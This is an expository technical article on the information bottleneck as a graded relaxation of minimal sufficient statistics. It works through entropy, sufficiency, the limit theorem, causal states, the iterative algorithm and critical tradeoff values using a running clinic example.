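# The Information Bottleneck as a Graded Relaxation of Minimal Sufficiency

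## Sufficient statistics and the information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a method from information theory for compressing one variable while keeping its information about another. A recording of speech, for example, contains the words along with the speaker's accent and pitch and background noise, and someone who wants only the words can discard most of it. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) framed this as the optimisation problem of finding the most compressed summary of the recording that still carries a given amount of information about the words. Researchers have since used the method to cluster documents, to study how neurons encode stimuli and, more controversially, to explain how deep neural networks learn.

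The information bottleneck generalises an older idea from statistics, the minimal sufficient statistic. A sufficient statistic is a summary of some data that keeps all the information relevant to an unknown quantity, and a minimal sufficient statistic is the smallest such summary. Sufficiency is all or nothing, so a summary that loses a little of the relevant information is insufficient, just like one that loses all of it. The bottleneck instead penalises a summary according to how much relevant information it loses, so insufficient summaries can still be ranked.

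X is the input, the variable to be summarised, and Y is the target, the variable the summary should give information about. The summary T is computed from X alone, possibly using random numbers.

### Measuring information in bits

Suppose patients arrive at a clinic with one of eight symptom patterns, all equally common. X is the pattern, and Y is 1 if the patient has a certain disease and 0 otherwise. The chance of disease depends on the pattern:

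| Pattern (X) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that Y = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Over all patterns together, half the patients have the disease.

**Entropy** is the average uncertainty about a variable's value, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). It is measured in bits and is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the value. Identifying one of eight equally likely patterns takes three questions, so H(X) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The disease is equally likely to be present or absent, so H(Y) = 1 bit.

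Seeing the pattern reduces the uncertainty about the disease without removing it. For a patient at 0.9 or 0.1 the remaining entropy is 0.469 bits, and for a patient at 0.8 or 0.2 it is 0.722 bits. Half the patients fall in each camp, so the average, which is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), comes to 0.595 bits. **Mutual information** is the drop in uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1 − 0.595 ≈ 0.405 bits.

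Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. A three-bit description that yields 0.405 bits about the disease is only partly wasteful.

**Kullback–Leibler divergence** compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes: D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]. It is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes drawn from p with a code designed for q. If a patient's true chance is 0.9, the divergence is 0.053 bits for an estimate of 0.8 and 2.54 bits for an estimate of 0.1. The measure is not symmetric, and it is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under p. Mutual information is the average divergence between the prediction made after seeing X and the prediction made without it. In the clinic, that divergence is 0.531 bits for the patterns at 0.9 or 0.1 and 0.278 bits for the rest, which again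 average to 0.405.

X and Y are **conditionally independent** given T when learning X does not change the probabilities of Y once T is known. This condition is written I(X;Y|T) = 0, or commonly as the chain X–T–Y.

The last tool is the **data-processing inequality**: if T depends on Y only through X, then I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). No amount of processing adds information about the target. The proof is short, and it yields something more useful than the inequality. One can split the information that X and T jointly carry about Y in two ways,

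I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T) = I(X;Y) + I(T;Y|X),

and the final term is zero, because T adds nothing for someone who already has X. Hence

I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = I(X;Y|T).

The left side is the information about Y that the summary T loses. The right side is the information about Y that the original data X could still add once T is known. The right side is never negative, which gives the inequality, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given T.

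### Summaries that lose nothing

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced sufficient statistics in the early 1920s. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby write his condition as p(x|t,y) = p(x|t) in *Learning and Generalization with the Information Bottleneck*. Given the summary t, the data x has the same distribution for every value of the unknown quantity y, so the remaining detail in x does not help to find y.

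Suppose we toss a coin three times, and it lands heads with unknown probability y. A sequence with k heads has probability y^k(1−y)^(3−k). If we learn only that there were two heads, the sequence was HHT, HTH or THH, each with probability one third whatever the value of y. Once we know the count, the order of the tosses gives no further information about y, so the count is sufficient. If we learn only that most of the tosses were heads, the sequence was either HHH or one of the three with two heads. The probability that it was HHH depends on y: it is 1/4 if y = 1/2 and 3/4 if y = 9/10. The majority is therefore not sufficient, because the exact count would give more information about y.

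A sufficient summary may be random. *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference* (Verdú, 2024) gives the example of reporting coin tosses in random order, which preserves all the information about the coin's bias.

Many summaries are sufficient, including the trivial one that keeps the whole sequence. Lehmann and Scheffé (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, wanted the one that simplifies a problem as far as possible without losing anything of value. They called a sufficient statistic minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. They also pointed out that for many purposes what matters is which data sets share a summary value, not how the resulting groups are labeled. For three tosses, the full sequence makes eight groups. The first toss together with the number of heads in the other two makes six, and is also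 sufficient. The total number of heads makes four. Either of the longer reports determines this total, and merging any two of its values destroys sufficiency, as it did for the majority report.

In the clinic example, the table gives the grouping directly. Two patterns can share a group only if the disease is equally likely under both, since otherwise knowing the pattern would help predict the disease even when the group is known. The eight patterns therefore form four pairs. A summary T that records only the pair has I(X;T) = 2 bits, compared with 3 for the full pattern, and keeps all 0.405 bits of information about the disease.

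### Sufficiency as preserved information

Fisher's condition does not involve a measure of information. Kullback and Leibler (1951) connected sufficiency to information in *On information and sufficiency*, and later writers usually state the result in terms of mutual information: T is sufficient exactly when I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). Shamir and colleagues attribute this form to Kullback and Leibler. By the identity for the loss, at least when the quantities are finite, equality is equivalent to I(X;Y|T) = 0, which means that X and Y are conditionally independent given T.

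According to Verdú, Kullback and Leibler's 1951 theorem concerned the divergence between two hypotheses, such as a coin with bias 0.5 and a coin with bias 0.9. Under the theorem, a summary is sufficient for telling the two apart exactly when it preserves the divergence between them. Kullback and Leibler did not require the divergence to be finite, and the result can fail when it is infinite. If one hypothesis allows an outcome that the other rules out, the divergence is infinite, and it stays infinite under a summary that records only whether that outcome occurred. Such a summary preserves the divergence but is not sufficient. The proposal to test sufficiency by mutual information came from the statistician Dennis Lindley, who required the summary and the full data to have equal mutual information with the parameter under every prior distribution over it.

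The test must hold for every prior because some priors let any summary pass. If someone is certain that the coin is fair, there is nothing to learn about the bias, so both mutual informations are zero and any summary passes. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare also include "every prior" in their statement of the equivalence. The bottleneck starts from one fixed joint distribution of X and Y instead. This makes no difference when Y has finitely many values and each has positive probability, as in the clinic example.

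Exact sufficiency is also sensitive to tiny differences in probability. If one entry in the table changes from 0.9 to 0.901, that pair has to split. If one entry in each pair changes this way, the minimal sufficient statistic becomes X itself, at the full 3 bits, even though no doctor would notice the differences. Probabilities from real data are almost never exactly equal.

Statisticians know a version of this problem as the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem. Under regularity conditions, a sufficient statistic whose dimension stays fixed as the sample grows exists only for exponential families, a class that includes coin tosses and the normal distribution. Both Shamir and colleagues and Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, cite the theorem as a reason to seek a looser requirement. Both omit the regularity conditions,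 without which the result can fail. In an example from Verdú, geometric waiting times are counted from an unknown start, and the smallest observation is sufficient at any sample size even though the family is not exponential. Such exceptions don't help much with a general joint distribution of X and Y.

### The bottleneck objective

Rate–distortion theory, the standard analysis of lossy compression, already provided a way to trade the size of a representation against its quality. One chooses a distortion function d(x,t) that measures how badly t represents x, then minimises I(X;T) subject to a cap on the average distortion.

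Tishby and colleagues objected to the first step because nobody can write down which features of a sound wave a listener's ear and brain rely on. Without that knowledge, choosing a distortion function means deciding arbitrarily which features matter. They proposed adding a second variable, such as a transcript of the speech, which people often have. A feature of the wave then matters if it helps to predict the transcript. If the target is the speaker's identity instead, different features matter. People still have to choose the target, but they can usually say what they want to know.

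The problem is then to choose the rule p(t|x), which gives the probability of each summary value for each input, so as to minimise

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term measures how many bits the summary retains about the input, and the second measures how many it retains about the target. The tradeoff parameter β is the maximum number of additional bits about the input worth retaining to gain one bit about the target. At β = 0, the best summary is a constant. Shamir and colleagues note that a constant remains optimal at least up to β = 1, because I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;T). As β grows without limit, the solution approaches a minimal sufficient statistic.

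Three summaries of the clinic's data show how β affects which summary is preferred. A constant retains no information about the pattern or the disease. The high/low split, which separates patterns 1–4 from patterns 5–8, retains 1 bit about the pattern and 0.390 bits about the disease, because the disease probability is 0.85 in one half and 0.15 in the other. The four pairs retain 2 bits about the pattern and 0.405 bits about the disease. The split beats the constant once β passes about 2.6. The second bit adds only 0.014 bits about the disease, so the pairs beat the split only when β is above roughly 70. Other summaries, including randomised ones, may do better than these three at a given β, and finding the best takes an iterative algorithm.

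Randomised rules are also why the bottleneck measures compression by I(X;T) rather than by the entropy of T. A summary can have many possible values and still retain little information about X if its value depends mostly on chance.

Tishby and colleagues did not assume a distortion function, but one appeared when they derived the conditions for a minimum. It is the divergence D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)) between the prediction from the input and the prediction from the summary. In the high/low split, the divergence is 0.016 bits when a 0.9 patient is treated as a 0.85 patient and 0.013 bits when a 0.8 patient is. The average, 0.014 bits, equals the information lost.

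The method requires the joint distribution of X and Y. Tishby and colleagues take it as given and leave its estimation to learning theory. In most applications people have only a sample, so they use the observed frequencies in its place.

Witsenhausen and Wyner studied a close variant of the information bottleneck problem in 1975, before it had that name and for a different purpose, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out. The position of β varies between papers. In the deep-learning version that Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe, β multiplies I(X;T) instead of I(T;Y), so a large β means heavy compression, whereas in the 1999 objective it means light compression.

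### The summary is not a hidden cause

Tishby et al. and Shamir et al. both warn against confusing a bottleneck variable with the kind of latent variable that statisticians fit to explain why two observables vary together.

In the clinic, the disease Y produces the symptoms X, and a triage nurse then turns the symptoms into a colour code T. The code depends on the disease only through the symptoms, so the chain T–X–Y holds by construction, whatever the joint distribution of X and Y. Changing the code does not change the disease. A hidden-variable model instead posits the chain X–T–Y, which is an empirical assumption that can be false, since it requires some unobserved factor T, perhaps an infection, to account for all the dependence between symptoms and disease.

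The chain X–T–Y means that X and Y are conditionally independent given T, which is the condition for sufficiency. A summary T that keeps all of X's information about Y therefore satisfies both chains, though this does not make T a cause of X or Y. If T loses some of that information, X–T–Y no longer holds, and I(X;Y|T) is the amount lost. The same quantity appears as an error term in work on natural latents, which are variables that make two or more observables conditionally independent and can also be determined from each observable alone.

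### How much a summary may lose

The question of how far a summary may fall short of sufficiency is nearly as old as sufficiency itself. Fisher (1922) defined the efficiency of a statistic as the proportion of the available relevant information that it uses, usually as a percentage. His "information" was a different quantity from Shannon's, as Kullback and Leibler remark. According to a reader's blog post, *Kullback and Leibler* (2014), the last section of their paper covers how to choose a summary of data in four categories when the summary has to be insufficient. Verdú suggests scoring a summary by the fraction of the squared Hellinger distance (another measure of how far apart two distributions are) that it preserves between two hypotheses, using the pair for which that fraction is smallest.

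These scores can disagree, sometimes badly. In an example from Verdú, a reading is low, middle or high, with probabilities 1/3, 2/3 and 0 under one hypothesis and 0, 2/3 and 1/3 under the other. The summary replaces each middle reading with low or high, chosen by a fair coin toss. If the hypotheses start out equally likely, the best guess between them is wrong one time in three, whether it uses the reading or the summary, so someone who only has to guess loses nothing. Yet the mutual information falls from 0.333 bits to 0.082, because the original reading sometimes identifies the hypothesis with certainty and the summary never does.

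The high/low split in the clinic is a milder case. A doctor who only has to classify each patient as sick or healthy is wrong 15% of the time with either the full pattern or the split. But a doctor who has to tell patients their risk will, with the split, say 85% to people whose true risk is 90% or 80%. How much information a summary can acceptably lose depends on its use, and mutual information is a suitable measure when the doctor needs the probabilities.

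One way to state the tolerance is to fix a threshold ε in advance and accept any summary that loses at most ε bits. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy set up the bottleneck in much this way, minimising I(X;T) subject to a lower bound on I(T;Y). The high/low split passes at ε = 0.02 and fails at ε = 0.01. Another way is to draw the whole tradeoff curve, which gives the largest achievable I(T;Y) at each value of I(X;T), and see where further bits add too little to be worth keeping. In the clinic, one bit is enough to retain at least 0.390 of the 0.405 bits available. The curve shows this, unlike a threshold alone, but one still has to choose where on the curve to stop.

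## Recovering the minimal sufficient statistic as a limit

The bottleneck's solution approaches a minimal sufficient statistic as β grows, apart from a complication with randomised summaries. When the input has finitely many values, one can also find that statistic without optimisation.

### Grouping inputs by what they predict

Each input x with nonzero probability has a row in the table of joint probabilities p(x,y). Dividing that row by its total gives p(y|x), the prediction from that input. The label G is the same for two inputs exactly when their predictions agree for every value of y.

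G is sufficient because knowing its label allows the same prediction as knowing the input. In the clinic example, G divides the inputs into four pairs, and I(X;G) = H(G) = 2 bits.

G is also minimal. If any other sufficient statistic S has the same value s for two inputs x and x′, then sufficiency requires p(y|x) = p(y|s) = p(y|x′), so both inputs have the same label in G. G is therefore a function of S, as Lehmann and Scheffé's definition requires. The argument carries over to continuous variables. Armstrong (2026) points out in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* that the prediction p(y|x) is itself a sufficient statistic, and that every other sufficient statistic determines it.

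Armstrong also proved that replacing X with a sufficient statistic leaves the whole tradeoff curve unchanged, so one can group the inputs first and solve the smaller problem. For the clinic, this reduces the table from eight rows to four. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) notes that the curve reaches its maximum, I(X;Y), once the summary has the H(S) bits needed to hold a full sufficient statistic S. The smallest H(S) is H(G), so the clinic's curve is flat from 2 bits onwards.

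### The limit theorem

Shamir and colleagues proved the formal link between the bottleneck and minimal sufficiency. Their Theorem 5 states that the minimal sufficient statistics are exactly the summaries T that minimize I(X;T) among those that maximize I(T;Y).

The largest possible I(T;Y) is I(X;Y), which T = X attains. Other summaries attain it exactly when the loss I(X;Y|T) is zero, which means they are sufficient. As *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* stresses, this loss is an average, whereas the usual definition of sufficiency has to hold for every outcome. The two conditions agree here because an average of non-negative terms is zero only if every term with positive probability is zero.

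It remains to find the smallest sufficient summary. If T uses no random numbers, then I(X;T) = H(T). If T is also sufficient, it determines G, and its entropy splits into two parts:

H(T) = H(G) + H(T|G).

The last term is zero exactly when G also determines T, so that T and G are the same grouping with different labels. The minimum is therefore H(G), and only G and its relabellings attain it. Suppose the triage nurse in the clinic uses five codes, one each for patterns 1 and 2 and one for each of the other three pairs. This summary is sufficient, but its entropy is 2.25 bits. The extra 0.25 bits arise because, for a quarter of patients, the code also distinguishes pattern 1 from pattern 2, which adds one bit that is irrelevant to the disease.

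In their own proof, Shamir and colleagues reach G by starting from any sufficient statistic and merging values under which the likelihoods of y differ only by a constant factor. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as merging values with equal predictions. They then show that the merged statistic is still sufficient and has strictly less information about X, unless the original was already minimal.

### Summaries that contain noise

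The theorem is exact only for summaries that use no randomness. Suppose the nurse writes down the pair and the result of a coin toss. The coin has nothing to do with the patient, so I(X;T) is still 2 bits and I(T;Y) still 0.405. This summary solves the minimisation problem, but it is not a minimal sufficient statistic, because nobody can work out the coin toss from the pair.

Shamir and colleagues define a statistic as a deterministic function of X, which rules the coin out, but their lemma about maximal I(T;Y) allows randomised summaries. The last step of their proof needs T to be deterministic. It infers that T must carry extra information about X if another sufficient statistic does not determine it, and the coin toss is a counterexample. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy state the equivalence for randomised summaries without this qualification. (They also print the condition for sufficiency as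 I(X;Y) = I(X;T), where the right-hand side should be I(T;Y).)

An identity from Armstrong helps to repair the statement. For any rule p(t|x), randomised or not,

I(X;T) = I(G;T) + I(X;T|G).

The last term is the number of bits in T that distinguish inputs with the same prediction. Averaging the rule over the inputs in each group removes exactly this term and leaves I(T;Y) unchanged. With the five codes, patients with pattern 1 or 2 then get one of the first two codes at random, and I(X;T) drops from 2.25 bits to 2.

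A randomised summary therefore solves the minimisation problem exactly when it determines G and carries no further information about X once G is known. In other words, it is a minimal sufficient statistic with some harmless noise attached. In practice, an algorithm that starts with more labels than it needs may end with two that give the same prediction and divide the same patients between them at random. Merging labels with equal predictions removes this noise. Armstrong's identity also applies to nearly optimal solutions. If the objective is within δ bits of its minimum, the summary carries at most δ bits of information about distinctions inside the groups.

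### How large β has to be

In Theorem 5, prediction has absolute priority, and size matters only among summaries that predict equally well. The bottleneck objective instead adds the two together. A short calculation shows how fast the difference disappears. Write L for the lost information I(X;Y) − I(T;Y). The objective is then

I(X;T) + βL − βI(X;Y),

and the last term is the same for every summary. For G, the first two terms come to H(G), since G loses nothing. The best summary at a given β must do at least as well, so I(X;T) + βL ≤ H(G), and hence

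L ≤ H(G)/β.

In the clinic example, the loss is at most 2/β bits, or 0.002 bits at β = 1,000, so it goes to zero as β grows. I(X;T) never exceeds 2 bits, and a summary that loses nothing needs at least 2 bits, so I(X;T) approaches 2 bits.

No finite β gives G exactly in this example. Every pattern is compatible with both sickness and health, so the optimal rule always gives some patients the wrong label at random. The chance of an error shrinks exponentially as β grows. At β = 1,000, a 0.9 pattern has about a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of getting the label for the 0.8 patterns.

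### Causal states

Physicists who study time series had arrived at the same grouping in a different way. They treat two histories of a process as equivalent if both give the same probabilities for every possible future, and they call the resulting groups **causal states**. Despite the name, the definition refers only to prediction. Causal states are the minimal sufficient statistics of a process's past for its future.

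For example, suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s. After a 0 it prints either symbol with equal probability, and after a 1 it always prints a 0. Only the last symbol of the history matters, so there are two causal states. One symbol in three is a 1, so the entropy of the state is 0.918 bits, but the past gives only 0.252 bits of information about the future. As in the clinic, the smallest lossless summary is considerably larger than the information it preserves. *Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) uses the example of a process that repeats 0011 forever. In that process both quantities are 2 bits, because the past fixes the phase of the cycle and the phase fixes the future.

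Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, compared this construction with the bottleneck. If an output depends only on the current input, two inputs belong to the same causal state exactly when they have the same p(y|x), so the causal states are the groups of G. Shalizi and Crutchfield concluded that the bottleneck should recover these states as β goes to infinity. They also found the same grouping in the work of the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who called it the statistical relevance basis and used it to analyse causation. As far as they knew, nobody had previously noticed its connection to sufficient statistics.

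They were less sure that the bottleneck's iterative algorithm remained valid in the limit. Still and colleagues, writing the tradeoff with λ = 1/β, showed that as λ falls to zero, the solution of the algorithm's equations assigns each history to the state whose prediction best matches its own. The causal states match perfectly. Finer groupings do too, but they do worse on the objective by λ times their extra entropy. The argument about assignments assumes that no two states tie for the best match. When two do tie, the history is split between them at random, which is the same harmless noise as before.

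At λ = 0, the penalty for a finer grouping disappears and only prediction counts, so the clinic's full three-bit pattern is as good as the four pairs. One therefore has to approach the limit from positive λ, or finite β, rather than drop the size term.

### The mistake about exponential families

Several papers motivate the bottleneck with an overstated claim. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) states that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for exponential families. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeats the sentence almost word for word, and *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (Piran, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2020) describes exponential families as the class for which such statistics exist.

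This is wrong, because the grouping construction produces a minimal sufficient statistic for any finite table. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby use one in the same paper. They divide their 4,096 input patterns into 64 groups whose members are related by rotation, and describe these groups as a minimal sufficient partition for rules with that symmetry. Mathematicians have constructed infinite families with no minimal sufficient statistic, but these are exotic and have little to do with the exponential form.

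The claim is probably a garbled version of the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (2022) and *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) both make clear that the theorem limits only sufficient statistics of fixed dimension. For example, the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, is not an exponential family. When its centre is unknown, the minimal sufficient statistic is the sorted list of all the readings. This statistic exists at every sample size, but it contains as many numbers as there are readings.

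A minimal sufficient statistic can take more bits to describe as the sample grows, even when it consists of a fixed number of values. For coin tosses, the count of heads is a single number however long the sequence. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, every count is equally likely too, so the count has log₂(n+1) bits after n tosses, which is 2 bits for three tosses and almost 10 for a thousand. The bottleneck is useful because a minimal sufficient statistic may be too large to use, and this can happen inside the exponential families as well as outside them.

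### Dependence on the prior

The exact statistic and the bottleneck also depend differently on the prior p(y), the target's distribution before the input is observed. The exact statistic groups two inputs x and x′ together if the ratio p(x|y)/p(x′|y) is the same for every y with positive probability. When p(x|y) is held fixed, the prior affects this grouping only by determining which values of y are possible.

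If a coin's probability of heads is either 1/2 or 9/10, the minimal sufficient statistic for three tosses is the number of heads, whether the prior odds between the two values are even or a thousand to one. But if the coin is either fair or two-headed, a single tail shows that it is fair. The minimal sufficient statistic then puts the seven sequences containing a tail in one group and the sequence of three heads in another.

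The bottleneck at finite β depends on the whole prior. Suppose 1% of the clinic's patients have the disease instead of half, while the sick and the healthy each show the same symptoms as before. The four predictions fall to 8.3%, 3.9%, 0.25% and 0.11%, but the four groups stay the same. The pattern now gives only 0.018 bits about the disease, because there is much less uncertainty to remove. The high/low split beats a constant only when β exceeds about 36, up from 2.6, and the four pairs beat the split only above about 900, up from 70. At β = 10, the best of the three summaries is now the constant, whereas in the original clinic it was the split. Using the same β in two populations may therefore give very different summaries, even if the sick and the healthy show the same symptoms in both.

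### Sensitivity to small changes

The minimal sufficient statistic separates patterns whose disease probabilities differ even slightly. If the probability of disease for pattern 1 is 0.9001 instead of 0.9, one of the four groups splits in two and the statistic grows from 2 bits to 2.25. The extra quarter of a bit provides only about five billionths of a bit of information about the disease. Under the bottleneck objective, the five groups score better than the original four only when β exceeds roughly 50 million.

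Sampling error makes this worse. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 patients with each pattern and groups the patterns by observed frequency. Even if the true probabilities within each pair are identical, the chance that all four pairs show exactly equal frequencies is less than one in a million. The grouping construction is safe when the distribution is known, but it is nearly useless on raw frequencies because it will usually return something near X itself. Still and colleagues dealt with this problem for time series by correcting for fluctuations in the estimated probabilities, so that the method would find the right number of causal states instead of fitting the noise. Armstrong also warns that his exact equalities do not carry over to approximate sufficiency, so one cannot assume that the original pairs are a perfect substitute for X in that case.

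Shalizi and Crutchfield drew the same contrast between causal states and the bottleneck. Causal states cannot discard any predictive information, even to make the description much smaller. The bottleneck can, giving up 1/β bits of predictive information for each bit it saves in the description. They considered both this linear exchange and the choice of β ad hoc. They recommended the bottleneck for practical lossy compression and causal states for describing the intrinsic structure of a natural process. That advice is sound if the process is known exactly, but when its probabilities are estimated, even someone who wants the intrinsic structure has to decide which differences are too small to count.

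## Computing the tradeoff curve

Each point on the tradeoff curve solves the bottleneck problem for one value of β, so drawing the curve requires solving the problem many times. For Gaussian variables, there is an exact formula. Finite tables like the clinic's are usually handled with an iterative algorithm from the 1999 paper that introduced the bottleneck method. For complicated distributions outside these cases, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy consider the problem practically impossible to solve, even numerically.

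### The equations and the iteration

Tishby and colleagues set the derivative of the objective to zero and found that the best rule p(t|x) must satisfy three equations at once:

(1) p(t|x) = p(t) · 2^(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))) / Z(x)

(2) p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x)

(3) p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t)

Z(x) makes the probabilities for input x add up to 1. The base is 2 because D is in bits; it would be e if D used natural logarithms. Equations 2 and 3 only restate the rules of probability. Under equation 1, an input usually gets a label whose prediction is close to the input's own, and a larger β strengthens this preference. Equation 1 also favors common labels over rare ones.

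The equations are circular, since the rule depends on the labels' predictions and the predictions depend on the rule. The algorithm therefore starts from a guess and improves it:

1. Choose β, a number of labels and a starting rule p(t|x), normally with some randomness in it.
2. Use equation 2 to find how often each label occurs.
3. Use equation 3 to find each label's prediction.
4. Compute the divergence from every input's prediction to every label's prediction.
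5. Use equation 1 to compute a new rule.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the objective stops falling, then record I(X;T) and I(T;Y).

For the clinic at β = 3, we start from the high/low split, where the two labels are equally common and predict disease with probability 0.85 and 0.15. For a 0.9 patient, the divergence is 0.016 bits to the high label and 2.018 bits to the low one. The difference is 2.002 bits, so equation 1 gives odds of 2^(3 × 2.002), or about 64 to 1, in favour of the high label. For a 0.8 patient, the odds are about 23 to 1. Some patients now get the wrong label, which lowers the high label's prediction from 0.85 to 0.831. The next pass lowers it to 0.825, and it settles at 0.822.

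The process converges because each step minimises the same quantity,

I(X;T) + β × (average divergence),

over one set of distributions while holding the others fixed. The quantity can never rise, and it cannot fall below zero. Once equations 2 and 3 hold, it differs from the bottleneck objective only by a constant.

### Local optima and starting points

Convergence does not guarantee the best solution. Tishby and colleagues point out that the quantity is convex in each distribution separately but not in all of them together, so the iteration can converge to different solutions depending on where it starts.

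The trivial summary, in which the label is independent of the input, satisfies all three equations at every β. Suppose the clinic's iteration starts with patterns 1, 2, 7 and 8 under one label and patterns 3 to 6 under the other. The probability of disease is then 0.5 under both labels. Every patient's divergence is the same for both labels, so one pass produces the trivial summary, even at a β of 1,000. A small random disturbance would let the iteration escape.

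Labels can also disappear permanently. Strouse and Schwab (2016) observe in *The deterministic information bottleneck* that a label with probability zero stays at zero, because equation 1 multiplies by p(t). A run that starts with too few labels cannot add more, and a run that loses one early cannot recover it. They therefore start with as many labels as inputs.

The simplest precaution is to run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest objective. Another is to change β gradually, using each solution as the start for the next. Tishby and colleagues suggest raising β from a low value, an approach known as deterministic annealing. This requires disturbing the labels slightly at each step, because identical labels never separate by themselves. Lowering β from a high value avoids this problem, because labels only need to merge, but it requires a good solution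 at the starting value.

The practical effect of the initialization is less clear. Strouse and Schwab write that the objective seems smooth enough for the solution not to depend on the initialization, but their experiments partly contradict this. When they started with most of the probability on a single label, the algorithm skipped many of the solutions with low I(T;Y), and at the top of the curve it failed to extract all the available information.

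A finished solution can be tested. For any candidate prediction r, compute

C(r) = Σₓ p(x) 2^(−β D(p(y|x)‖r)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) = Σₜ p(t) 2^(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))), the same normalising number as before. If C(r) is above 1, adding a rare label with prediction r lowers the objective, so the solution is not optimal. If C(r) is at most 1 for every r, no better solution exists. The test comes from rate–distortion theory, and it works because the bottleneck becomes a convex problem, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note, when one treats the predictions themselves as the things to compress. With a yes-or-no target, r is a single probability, and checking a fine grid of values is easy. For the clinic at β = 3, C equals 1 at the two labels' predictions, 0.178 and 0.822, and is lower elsewhere, for example 0.88 at r = 0.5. The solution is therefore the best possible.

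### The clinic's curve

Each hard grouping above can be plotted as a point (I(X;T), I(T;Y)). The constant is at (0, 0), the high/low split at (1, 0.390), the four pairs at (2, 0.405) and the full pattern at (3, 0.405).

The iteration fills in the points between:

| β | I(X;T) in bits | I(T;Y) in bits | Best summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0 | 0 | constant |
| 2.5 | 0.541 | 0.247 | noisy high/low split |
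| 3 | 0.753 | 0.325 | noisy high/low split |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.385 | nearly exact split |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.390 | split |
| 100 | 1.850 | 0.403 | noisy pairs |
| no limit | 2.000 | 0.405 | pairs |

At β = 2.5, the best rule gives the high label to 93% of the 0.9 patients and 87% of the 0.8 patients, and does the same for the other half of the clinic with the labels reversed. The noise falls mostly on the patients for whom the label matters less. A cruder rule that also uses 0.541 bits records the exact split for a random 54.1% of patients and leaves the rest blank. It keeps only 0.211 bits about the disease, compared with 0.247 for the best rule.

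The slope of the curve at each point is 1/β, which gives a quick check on computed values. Between β = 2.5 and β = 3, for instance, I(T;Y) rises by 0.078 bits while I(X;T) rises by 0.212 bits. The ratio is 0.37, which is between 1/3 and 1/2.5 as it should be. I(T;Y) never exceeds I(X;T), so the slope at the origin is at most 1, and in the clinic example it is 1/2. Tishby and colleagues therefore cannot be right that the curve leaves the origin with infinite slope.

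Equal steps in β do not give evenly spaced points on the curve. Between β = 10 and β = 50 the solution hardly moves from the split, because the curve bends sharply at 1 bit. Sampling β coarsely between 50 and 1,000 may miss most of the curve between 1 and 2 bits.

### Critical values of β

The constant summary stops being the best one at some critical value of β. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, studied how to predict that value from the data. A non-trivial summary is better than the constant when I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) is negative, so the critical value is the inverse of the largest possible ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T). They also proved that the constant is not the best summary at any β above the critical value.

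The largest ratio can be hard to find, but their Theorem 4 gives an upper bound on the critical value. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each input and compute

Var h(X) / Var E[h(X)|Y].

The numerator is the variance of h over all inputs, and the denominator is the variance over Y of the average of h given Y. A constant representation cannot be optimal at any β above this ratio. The smallest ratio over all functions h is 1/ρ², where ρ is the **maximal correlation**, the largest correlation between any function of X and any function of Y.

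For a yes-or-no target, the best h is the predicted probability. In the clinic, its variance is ½(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.125. Its average is 0.75 among the sick and 0.25 among the healthy, and the variance of these averages is 0.0625. The first variance is twice the second, so the squared maximal correlation is 0.5, and the best summary must stop being constant at some β no greater than 2. A numerical search finds no summary that gives more than half a bit about the disease per bit about the pattern, so 2 is the exact threshold in this example.

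When the summary is nearly constant, each pass of the iteration multiplies a small difference between the labels' predictions by about β/2. The difference shrinks to zero at β = 1.9 and grows by only 5% per pass at β = 2.1. A program that stops when the objective barely changes may therefore stop too early when β is just above 2 and report that no useful summary exists.

Wu and colleagues also give a simpler bound that needs only a subset of the inputs. For a subset with probability P, the bound is

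(1/P − 1) / E[p(y|subset)/p(y) − 1],

where the average is over targets drawn from within the subset. A subset gives a low value if it is large, if its members predict the target confidently, and if that target is uncommon elsewhere. For patterns 1 to 4 in the clinic the bound is 1/0.49, or about 2.04, which is almost exact. The hard split itself beats the constant only above 2.56, so between 2 and 2.56 every useful summary is a noisy one.

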